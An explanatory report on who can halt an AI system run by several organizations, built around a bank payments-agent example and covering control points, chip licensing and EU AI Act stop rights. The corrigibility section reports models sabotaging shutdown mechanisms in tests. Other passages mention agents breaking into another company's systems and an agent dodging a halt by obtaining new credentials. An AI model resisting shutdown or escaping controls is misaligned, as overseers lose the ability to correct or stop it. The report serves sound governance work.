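# Who can halt an AI system run by several organizations

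## What does it mean to halt an AI system that several organizations run?

To halt an AI system is to stop all or part of it on purpose. A halt can be as small as suspending one customer's account or as large as closing the data centre where the system runs. If a single company trained the model, owned the machines and used the system only in its own business, that company could halt it alone. But in many commercial systems, one company trains the model, another rents out the computers, a third writes the product, and the organization that uses the product may have a contract only with the company that wrote it. Each of them can stop some part of the system, but it is much less clear that any of them can stop the whole system, or has the right to.

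### The parties, in one example

A bank might offer its business customers an AI agent that pays their bills. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one.) This agent would read the invoices in a customer's mailbox, check them against the customer's orders and pay them by card, up to a monthly limit the customer sets.

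Several organizations are involved. The *developer* trained the model and controls its original *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *host* is the cloud company whose machines run the model. A software vendor wrote the product, the program that feeds invoices to the model and acts on its output. The bank is the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system in its own work or services, and its customers are the users. A card network carries the payments, and financial regulators supervise the bank.

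Something close to this already exists. Santander (2026) announced on 2 March what it called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The payment was a pilot in a controlled environment, not a product on sale. The bank used its own payments infrastructure, Mastercard supplied a service that lets agents pay within preset limits, and the company PayOS helped orchestrate the transaction. According to Digital Watch's *Santander and Mastercard complete Europe's first AI agent payment*, the system also used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and Copilot Studio, which would add a developer and a host to the organizations involved, though Santander's announcement does not mention Microsoft.

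When the imagined agent makes a payment, the vendor's program sends the text of an invoice to the model. The model returns text that amounts to "pay this supplier 4,200 euros". The program checks the amount against the customer's limit and submits the payment with a credential, a digital key that the bank has issued. The card network passes the request to the bank, which approves or refuses it. The model never communicates directly with the payment system. In *The Law of Stop*, a long legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) emphasizes that a model produces only requests, and that whoever controls the program's permissions can block an action whatever the model's output.

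The EU's AI Act classifies the parties differently. Under its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the developer and the vendor are both "providers" and the bank is a "deployer". The vendor is more exactly a "downstream provider", because it builds someone else's model into its system. The Act has no separate term for the host. Its collective term, "operator", covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, and a company that only rents out machines appears to be none of these.

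### The range of halts

Now suppose that the developer updates the model and the agent begins to mistake payment reminders for new invoices. It pays some suppliers twice. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident-response framework for advanced AI models, lists twenty measures that a developer might take when a model already in use goes wrong. They run from blocking single users and capping the number of requests, through removing features and tools, to pulling the model from the market, cutting the power and destroying the model. Developers can combine them, and can set some to trigger automatically. For the payments agent, the main options are these:

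| Halt | Effect on the payments agent | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The agent can make only a few payments an hour | Double payments, at a slower rate |
| Suspending an account | One customer's agent stops | The same fault at every other customer |
| Disabling one capability | The agent still reads and sorts invoices but cannot pay | Payments that the program has already submitted |
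| Stopping inference (the running of the model) | The model produces no new output | Payments that the program has already queued |
| Revoking credentials | The program can no longer pay with the bank's key | The program itself, which may retry or switch to another route |
| Recalling the product | The agent goes out of service at every customer | The same model inside other products |
| Closing the data centre | Everything in the building stops, including other companies' services | Copies in other data centres |

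Under the AI Act, a "recall" can include disabling a system that deployers already have, while a "withdrawal" only keeps a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A vendor could therefore withdraw the payments agent and still leave it paying reminders at every bank that had already bought it.

A narrow halt does less damage than a broad one but requires preparation. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, a May 2026 article for the financial technology trade, lists the requirements for a targeted shutdown: an inventory of where AI runs, a map of what depends on it, clear ownership and a rehearsed procedure. Without these, operators may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and switching off infrastructure that many others use. A similar problem arose in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer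 of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts.

Companies are starting to sell tools that halt AI systems more selectively. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the order will hold even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's claim about its own product.

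None of these halts recovers money already paid. Perez lists what survives every kind of interruption, including messages already sent, orders and payments already placed, and records already changed. The bank would still have to recover the second payments from each supplier. A careless halt can also make matters worse. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where operators must shut down in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the release they are trying to prevent. Similarly, if somebody cuts the power after the bank's agent has paid forty invoices but before it has recorded them, the agent may pay all forty again when it restarts.

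### What has to come together

A halt requires somebody who knows of the danger, somebody with *stop authority* (the recognised right, under law, contract or internal rules, to order a halt), somebody with *stop capability* (the technical means to carry it out) and somebody willing to accept the consequences. In a small firm that runs its own system, one person may fill all four roles. Perez argues that AI agents divide these roles among different parties, so the party with the legal right may lack the means, the party that sees the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from the system has little reason to interrupt it.

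In the example, a bookkeeper at one of the bank's customers notices the double payments on a Monday morning, switches off that company's agent, which is the only one the bookkeeper can switch off, and calls the bank. The bank has the right to suspend the service, which it offers under its own name, but the vendor controls the program. On its own, the bank can only refuse the card payments, while the agent goes on reading reminders and submitting new requests. The vendor's engineers could switch the program off in a minute, but the vendor sells the same agent to thirty other banks, none of which has complained yet, and each idle day costs it fees. The developer could cut the vendor's access to the model, but nobody there has seen any of these invoices, and the cut would also take down whatever else the vendor sells. The regulator can put pressure on the bank, perhaps a week later.

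*Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) reports that few banks can name the person authorized to stop a failing AI system. Banks generally buy their AI from outside, so the vendor often has the power to spot a fault and take the system offline, while the bank answers to the regulator. A manager the bank appoints to shut the system off has no real authority to do so unless the vendor's contract grants it. Duffus and May cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% of whom named either reporting AI failures to regulators or the procedure for shutting off a model as the area where they felt least prepared. Duffus and May both work for Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey and has a compliance business, and the figure measures how prepared people feel, not how any actual halt went.

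Perez offers broader evidence that a party can have the authority to halt a system without the capability, or the reverse, from a set of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a halt was possible but did not happen, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional basis for it, so somebody had the practical means but no clear right to use them. Cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the practical means. The payments agent belongs to both groups, since it is an AI agent and the harm it does is economic. Two language models from rival laboratories coded the incidents under a protocol that Perez fixed beforehand, and a judgement about what could have stopped an incident is always partly guesswork.

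Willingness to halt a system is easy to overlook because it appears on no diagram of the system. *Deployment Corrections* notes that a shutdown can break customers' applications, send those customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but no other businesses depended on either one yet. The paper warns that companies may hesitate more as dependence grows. A *fallback* helps most, meaning a manual process, older version or other supplier that takes over when a system is halted. Duffus and May write that the switch "exists only on paper" if managers will not turn off a failing system because essential work would stop with it.

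Someone with the knowledge, the right and the means to halt a system may still let it run. For example, the rules require pilots to break off an unstable approach to the runway and go around, but according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of cases.

### Corrigible models and workable arrangements

Much of the research on AI shutdown starts from the worry that the system itself might work against the halt. A *corrigible* system accepts correction or shutdown by those entitled to order it, without resisting or working around them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the idea its standard form in *Corrigibility*. In their account, a corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button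 if they break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They thought this needed special effort because a system that pursues almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run, and so has a default reason to avoid shutdown. Some experiments support this worry. In tests that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, though the comparable rate was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios. Newer formal work, such as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), keeps the core of the definition, including the requirement that any agents the system creates also obey shutdown commands.

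The 2015 definition refers to "the programmers", a single group that built the system and can shut it down. The payments agent has no such group. If the bank orders the agent to stop and the vendor orders it to continue, even perfect obedience doesn't settle which order it should follow. Obeying the wrong person is also a failure. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

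A model's acceptance of shutdown therefore does not ensure that the organizations running it can shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a corrigible system as one that will not work against its operators when safe shutdown procedures are "already designed and ready to execute". In the bank's case, nobody has designed them, so even a perfectly corrigible agent would keep paying reminders twice until the bookkeeper's news reached an engineer with permission to act. Conversely, if the bank can revoke the program's credential, it can stop the payments even when the model outputs arguments against stopping. That protection lasts only as long as the agent cannot alter or get around the control, for instance by obtaining another credential, so Perez wants halts to rely on controls outside the agent's reach.

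### Why "one off switch" is a poor description

The "kill switch" that politicians and journalists describe would work only in some cases. According to A-Team Insight's article, an emergency order to one data centre could stop a system concentrated there. But financial firms build their systems to survive the loss of a building, so traffic may move to another region and queued tasks may continue. Perez counts at least six places where a running agent can be interrupted, from the model and its tools down to the processors and the power supply. Different organizations usually control them, and no single one stops everything. Customers can't shut off the machines themselves either. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava explains that companies now ask vendors for stop rights in their contracts because the machines are no longer on their own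 premises.

It is more useful to ask which activity has to stop than whether the whole system is on or off. If the bank refuses every payment the agent submits, the double payments stop, even though the model, the program and the servers keep running. If the agent had instead been leaking customers' invoices to strangers, refusing card payments would not have stopped the leak.

The question "who can halt it?" can be answered only for a particular system and a particular danger. A usable answer names who would notice the problem, who may order a halt, who can carry it out and at which *control point* (a place where someone can cut something off, such as an access key or a power supply). It also covers how fast that can happen, what keeps running, who pays, what serves as the fallback and who may switch the system on again. One organization need not do all of this. Perez points out that one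 party can hold the authority and another the capability, provided that the first can order the second to act and the second must keep the means ready. For the double payments, a decent answer might be that the bank's duty manager can order a halt at any hour, the vendor must disable payments within fifteen minutes, the bank refuses the agent's cards in the meantime, and staff pay urgent invoices by hand until the duty manager approves a restart. The same plan would not help if a thief had copied the model weights.

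## Which organization can stop which part of the system?

Suppose that by ten o'clock on Monday the bank's agent has paid 300 reminders as if they were new invoices. Another 20 wrong payments are passing through the card network and await the bank's approval. A further 200 are queued in the vendor's program, which will submit them over the next hour. Customers' mailboxes hold unread reminders that the model will soon mistake for invoices. No halt can recover the 300 completed payments. Each party's ability to stop the rest by acting alone depends on its place in the chain between the customer's screen and the power supply.

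### The customer and the bank

A customer's off switch works within seconds if the program checks it before every payment. If the program checks it only before reading a new invoice, that customer's queued payments still go out.

The bank can protect all its customers at once. All the agent's payment requests go through the bank's payment system, so a rule that refuses them takes effect with the next request. The 20 payments in transit fail, and the 200 in the queue fail as the program submits them. Payments for genuine bills due that day also fail. The rule doesn't empty the queue, and many programs retry failed requests. If the bank lifts the rule before anybody clears the queue, the duplicates may still go through.

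The bank could instead cancel the program's credential. That lasts longer, but the bank can cancel only the credentials it issued. The program would keep reading invoices in customers' mailboxes, using credentials issued by other companies. If a customer has linked an account at a second bank, the program may also be able to pay from there.

Agents that delegate work to other agents are harder to stop, because each helper may hold its own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 proposal for building legal limits into the software around agents, would derive every helper's credential from a parent credential, so that cancelling the parent cancels them all. Every service that the helpers use would have to recognize the cancellation. After a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared software repository in July 2026, Perez identified the channel through which agents communicate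 as something else that could be cut off.

To stop one agent without stopping others, the bank must also be able to tell them apart. If all customers' agents pay with one shared key, the bank has to stop them all to stop one. The bank can't always distinguish agents by their models, because two agents built from the same release have identical weights and, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, the same digital fingerprint of those weights. Researchers have therefore proposed separate identifiers for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an early version in which the deployer attaches an identifier to the agent's outputs. A unique identifier can link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares identifiers to the process numbers that let an operating system restrict one program without restricting others.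 Access keys already partly serve this purpose, but each is valid for only one service. Attackers can also steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

An identifier can be used to stop an agent only if somebody checks it and refuses the request. A separate payment key for each customer would be enough for the bank to do this. Separate keys would help a great deal if a thief took over one customer's agent, but they would help very little on this Monday because every customer's agent has the same fault.

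### The vendor

The vendor decides which tools the model may use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares four large suppliers of AI models (AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), all of which let builders restrict the actions a model can request and the inputs it can supply. Removing the payment tool prevents new payments, but stopping the 200 already in the queue requires a separate command because the model has finished with them.

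Freezing that queue is probably the most useful step anyone can take at ten o'clock, and only the vendor can do it cleanly. The vendor can no longer stop the 20 payments already in the card network.

Shutting down a faulty copy of the program may not stop the program. Vendors often run such programs in containers, which are packaged copies that management software starts and replaces automatically. A new copy may start moments later and take up the same queue, and A-Team Insight warns that it may start in a different location. To keep the program stopped, an engineer has to set the management software to run no copies. The vendor can do this for one bank or for all thirty-one that use the agent. Stopping it for all of them also stops payments at banks that have noticed nothing wrong, though they have the same faulty model.

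Automatic controls can act much faster than an engineer. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the chip company NVIDIA says its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when it tries to leave its permitted boundary. The payments agent never tries to leave its boundary, since it pays a known supplier, with a valid key, within the customer's monthly limit. An automatic control would catch the fault only if somebody had written a rule against paying the same bill twice.

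### The developer

The vendor's program reaches the model through the developer's interface, so the developer can slow, suspend or end the vendor's access. Ansari found that developers already control access by organization, project or individual key. They also limit each customer's request rate. Anthropic's published limits ran from 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier to 4,000 for a much higher one, so a developer could slow a large customer eighty-fold by changing a setting.

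The idea of graded restrictions after release goes back to *Deployment Corrections*, in which O'Brien, Ee and Williams described a routine of preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), added that developers need thresholds for acting and continuous logs so they know when they have crossed one. In the double-payment example, a developer that had prepared in this way might first cap the vendor's requests, then return the vendor to the model version from before the update, and cut access only if that failed. Restoring the older version is the developer's best remedy because the update caused the fault and the vendor's other products could keep working. But the developer must have kept that version available, and someone must tell the developer about the double payments.

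Axios reports that OpenAI now requires staff to pause an agent's activity when the company's monitoring flags it as potentially dangerous, unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI introduced the rule after its agents broke into another company's systems. The monitor looks for signs of danger in an agent's written reasoning, which may show none if the agent has mistaken a reminder for an invoice.

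If the developer cuts off the vendor's access to the model, the remaining reminders go unread, but the 200 queued payments still go out. The vendor's other products also fail. Withdrawing the model from all customers would do far more damage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

The agent may keep running even after the developer cuts off its model, because some programs automatically call another supplier's model when the first stops responding. After Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, Chizhik (2026), in *Frontier model offline by official order*, told cloud customers that the design of their own systems determines whether such a withdrawal causes an outage or a seamless switch. A seamless switch is better for customers who want reliable service, but it lets the payments agent carry on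 with a new model and the same keys when someone is trying to stop it. The new model might read reminders correctly, since the fault came from the first developer's update, but perhaps nobody has tested it on these invoices.

### The host

Perez notes that the program and the model ordinarily run on different firms' servers, so there may be two hosts. The program's host can suspend the vendor's account and stop everything the vendor runs there, including the queue. The model's host can stop the model from answering, but the program and its queue would keep running elsewhere. Once either host decides to act, it can do so quickly by disabling an account, shutting down servers or blocking network traffic.

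Closing one data centre often does less to stop an agent than disabling an account. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS, customers can let Bedrock choose a region for each request, either within a geography such as the EU or anywhere in the world. If one data centre shuts down, requests may therefore go to another, and the agent may only slow down. To stop the model itself, the host has to disable it in every region. Records of cloud outages would show how well automatic rerouting works in real failures.

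People who want to regulate AI have long seen hosts as a place to do it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) presented compute providers, the companies that rent out large-scale computing power, as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. In Ansari's summary, they could secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. The paper dealt with computing on the scale of the most advanced models and did not cover services that sell access to ready-made ones. Ansari thinks the argument also holds for models in use but expects it to be harder to apply. A company training a large model is an identifiable customer with a long job, while a model in use receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs.

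A host can halt a system when someone else asks, but it is badly placed to discover that a halt is needed. In the case of the payments agent, the host's customer is the vendor, and the bank's customers are two steps further away. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may use automated tools to detect breaches of its own terms or the developers' policies, but paying a bill twice probably breaches neither.

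### Power and licensed chips

The data-centre operator or the electricity company can cut the power. This is fast, but it also stops everything else that runs on that power, and Perez adds that it may corrupt the logs. The bank would need those logs to work out which suppliers it had paid twice.

Chip makers have much less control over a chip once they have sold it. Perez observes that export controls govern who may acquire chips, not what the chips do afterwards. Several researchers want to change this with chips that need a licence to run. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 paper by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module that ties a chip's operation to a licence key, which the owner must renew periodically. According to Axios, the center says versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get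 around them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips carried the mechanism.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a licence unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used it up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip to make the lock harder to remove. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It issues a single-use number, and the licensing authority returns a licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the licence and increases its allowance. Without an allowance, it blocks the part of the chip it guards.

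The design works by withholding permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. This makes it slow, since a chip with a week's allowance left could run for another week. The licence also covers all computation, so a refusal aimed at the payments agent would stop whatever else used those chips. Licensing makes more sense against stolen chips or a very large training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a "pause button" for governments, but manufacturers would have to build it into future chips, probably under regulation or a treaty.

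### Copies of the weights and the four ways of supplying a model

All these halts depend on somebody knowing where the model is running. Anyone with a copy of the weights can restart the model elsewhere, so the developer's control depends heavily on how it supplies the model.

A developer that serves the model only through its own interface keeps the most control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the actions available to such a developer, including monitoring how customers use the model, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. The developer can also repair the model for all users at once. If the vendor in the bank example buys access this way, the developer can cut the vendor off without asking anyone.

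When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may have to ask that company to shut it off. AWS runs Bedrock's models in accounts that AWS staff own and operate, and the developers have no access to those accounts. Perez's list of control points puts the model's servers under the developer's control, which is accurate for a developer's own interface but not for Bedrock.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 shows how a developer can ask a cloud company to cut off access to a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. At 9:26 p.m., AWS announced that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the AWS status notice. Axios' *How Amazon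 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that access to Fable ended at about 10 p.m. The process took less than five hours, but this was an easy test because Anthropic was asking AWS to help it comply with a government order. Law and contract determine whether a cloud company must obey such a request when it would rather keep selling the model.

The organization able to turn off a model can depend on which service a vendor buys it through, even when the cloud company is the same. When AWS (2026) announced Fable 5, it offered the model through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles billing and login.

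Resale also affects what the developer can see. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that with earlier models on Bedrock, developers never saw customers' prompts or the models' answers. Anthropic required 30 days of access to both from customers using Fable 5. AWS's *Data retention* page has since labelled that setting "legacy" and states that Bedrock does not share customers' content with developers. A developer without that access would probably learn of the double payments only when someone complained.

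The weights of a private copy sit on machines that the customer controls, and the copy may be air-gapped (not connected to outside networks). The developer can withhold updates and support or demand that the customer stop, but it cannot shut the model down remotely. Only the customer and whoever supplies its machines and power can do that. Licensed chips could in principle give an outsider some control even over an air-gapped copy, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for licences that arrive on physical media. Until such chips are in use, the developer needs the customer's cooperation to halt the model. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found none adequate against an uncooperative deployer with the resources of a state.

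Once a developer publishes a model openly, it cannot shut down the copies that others have downloaded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can roll back all existing copies, and that the developer cannot ensure that users install a repaired version. Other people can retrain a copy, remove its safeguards, build it into an agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes fingerprints that can still help trace altered models to their source, though these are hard to preserve in open models, and developers can also monitor versions that other companies host publicly. A host can take down the version it serves. For dangerous systems that have spread further, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes tracing the hardware, for example through internet addresses,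 and expects a shutdown to be much harder on scattered personal computers than in data centres.

An open model would make little difference to the bank. If the vendor ran the payments agent on published weights, the developer could no longer restrict it or return it to the older version, although the vendor could do the latter if it had kept a copy. The bank could still refuse the payments, the vendor could still freeze the queue, and the program's host could still suspend the vendor's account, because these controls do not depend on who holds the weights. They fail when the harm does not involve the systems they control, such as when someone uses a copy of the model for a fraud that involves neither the bank nor the vendor.

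On this Monday, no single party can both stop the pending payments and correct the fault. The bank should refuse the 20 payments in transit while the vendor freezes the 200 in the queue. The developer should then restore the older model before anyone lets the agent read another reminder.

| Party | Switch | Reach | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Turns off its own agent | One company | Other customers, and perhaps payments already in the queue |
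| Bank | Refuses payments or cancels the payment key | All of the bank's customers, from the next request | The queue, keys from other issuers, and other banks |
| Vendor | Removes the payment tool, freezes the queue or stops the program | One bank or all thirty-one | Payments already submitted, and containers that restart automatically |
| Developer, own interface | Limits or ends access, or restores an older model | Every product that uses the interface | Queued payments, and programs that switch to another supplier |
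| Developer, resale through a cloud company | Asks the cloud company to act | All regions, if the company agrees | No direct control, and often no view of the fault |
| Developer, private copy | Withholds updates and support | Future versions | The copy keeps running |
| Developer, open weights | Stops publishing the model | Future downloads from the developer | Every copy already downloaded |
| Host | Suspends accounts, servers or network access | What the account or server runs | Services at other hosts, and traffic that moves to another region |
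| Data-centre operator or electricity company | Cuts the power | Everything in the building | Copies elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs |
| Chip-licensing authority (proposed) | Refuses to renew a licence | Every task on the licensed chips | Unlicensed chips, and any allowance not yet used |

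## Who may order a halt under today's laws and contracts?

The bank can refuse its agent's payments without anyone's permission because it owns the payment system. To require the vendor to freeze the queue or the developer to restore the older model, it needs a legal or contractual right. The EU's AI Act has unusually detailed rules on such rights, but most of them do not apply yet. Even when they do, they will probably not cover the payments agent.

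The Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person can have a loan. Others are safety components of products that Annex I covers, such as lifts and medical devices. Paying a company's invoices is on neither list.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU had planned to start the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The powers of public authorities started on time, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows.

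| Article | Who acts | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider and deployer | A way for people to interrupt the system | Postponed |
| 20 | Provider | Duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Postponed |
| 25 | Provider, reseller, deployer, supplier | Rules on who counts as the provider and who must help | Postponed |
| 26 | Deployer | Duty to suspend use | Postponed |
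| 79 | National authority | Power to order correction, withdrawal or recall | In force, with few rules yet to enforce |
| 93 | Commission | Power to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force |

Many older systems will be exempt from the postponed rules even once those rules take effect. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that first sells a loan-scoring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without the high-risk duties. Many cases could depend on whether a developer's update to the underlying model counts as a significant design change, which the amending law does not settle.

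### A faulty loan-scoring system in 2028

Suppose that in 2028 the bank starts using a new program to score personal loan applications. The same vendor sells it, and the same developer supplies the model. After a model update, the program starts giving lower scores to applicants who have taken parental leave. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider of this high-risk system and the bank is the deployer.

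The bank should already have a way to stop the loan program. In the European Commission's edition, Article 14 requires a high-risk system to reach the deployer in a form that lets the people overseeing it ignore or reverse its output and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the loan program, a safe state might mean that unfinished applications go to a human loan officer instead of counting as refusals. The vendor can build the measure into the program or specify one for the bank to carry out. However, built-in measures are required only "when technically feasible", and the overseers must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

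Article 26 then requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Together the two articles give the same people both the authority and the ability to stop the program, which few arrangements in this field do. However, they cover only the bank's own use of the program, so its loan officer cannot stop it at any other bank.

The bank must act first. If it has reason to think that using the program as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the national authority. If it identifies a "serious incident", which includes breaches of the laws protecting fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under a special rule, financial institutions satisfy the duty to monitor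 the system by following the governance rules of financial law. That rule mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend probably still applies.

Under Article 20, if the vendor has reason to think that the program breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the vendor learns that the program presents a risk, it must investigate the causes at once with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. This is the step that would protect applicants at the other banks.

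Neither article requires anyone to tell the developer, whose update caused the fault. The developer is a supplier to the vendor, not the provider of the loan program, so Article 20 does not require it to restore the older model. The vendor has to obtain that help by contract.

### How both sides could wait

The bank sees the refusals but not the cause. Its lawyers may want the vendor to confirm that the program is at fault before they suspend a product that handles thousands of applications. The vendor may find nothing wrong in its own tests and ask for the bank's logs before it disables anything, but the bank hesitates to share them because they are full of customers' financial details. Each can explain the delay by saying it is waiting for the other to do its part of a joint investigation.

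Under the Act's text, the bank has a weaker excuse for waiting than the vendor. The bank must suspend use when it has reason to consider that the program *may* present a risk, and it does not need the vendor's agreement. But "without undue delay" and "immediately" do not specify a number of hours, and a bank that suspends a sound program bears the cost alone. The vendor, however, must correct or disable the program only if it has reason to think the program breaches the Act. A program can meet every requirement and still be dangerous, in which case Article 20 requires the vendor to investigate and report but does not explicitly require it to switch anything off.

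The two parties can also disagree about which is the provider. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, although the parties may divide the duties differently by contract. If the bank sold the loan program to smaller lenders under its own brand, it could have to correct or disable code that only the vendor can change. The vendor would still have to give the bank information, technical access and other help.

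A company can also become a provider without intending to. If the bank's staff started using a general-purpose assistant to score loan applicants, they would change its purpose to a high-risk one, and the bank would take on the provider's duties. The assistant's original provider would normally have to cooperate, but not if it had clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The bank could then have a duty to fix the system with nobody obliged to help.

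The Act requires a written agreement between the vendor and the developer, setting out the information, capabilities, technical access and assistance that the vendor needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus extended this requirement to AI models and made breaches subject to fines. The article does not mention a right to halt or restore a model, but a sensible agreement would include one, since the vendor must be able to correct its program immediately. The exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. On its face, then, the rule requires an agreement even with a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, though it is hard to see how that would work.

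The Brussels think tank CERRE doubts that fixed roles can capture these arrangements at all. Its *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often far more complex and changeable than the Act's list of operators. Even the loan program, which involves only four companies, shows the difficulty.

### What public authorities can order

If the bank and the vendor keep waiting, a national authority can intervene, normally the financial supervisor for a bank's high-risk systems. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaches the Act, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, and set a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market, or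 withdraw or recall it. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

This procedure is slow for an emergency. The evaluation has no deadline, and under the EU's general market-surveillance regulation of 2019 the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is urgent. The orders also go to "operators", a term that leaves out hosts. An authority might still reach a host through the 2019 regulation, which lets it require internet companies to restrict access to an online interface when nothing else can remove a serious risk.

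Article 82 requires a national authority to order measures when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people or their rights (SpringLex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, 2024). That would close the gap in Article 20. In December 2026, though, it is doubtful that an authority could use Article 82 on a loan program, because the EU has postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. For now, the national powers matter mainly for practices that the Act bans outright. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and an authority that finds one on sale can order its withdrawal.

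The Digital Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. The office can order such a system withdrawn or recalled and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a breach has to ask the office to investigate, and the office may take four months to say whether it will act. This regime covers a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not the vendor's loan program. If the developer's model is faulty, a national supervisor therefore deals with the program and the Commission with the model.

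Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but Article 93 contains no such condition for a withdrawal. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the developer still has to carry out the halt. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, made a stronger claim in September 2026 when he told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

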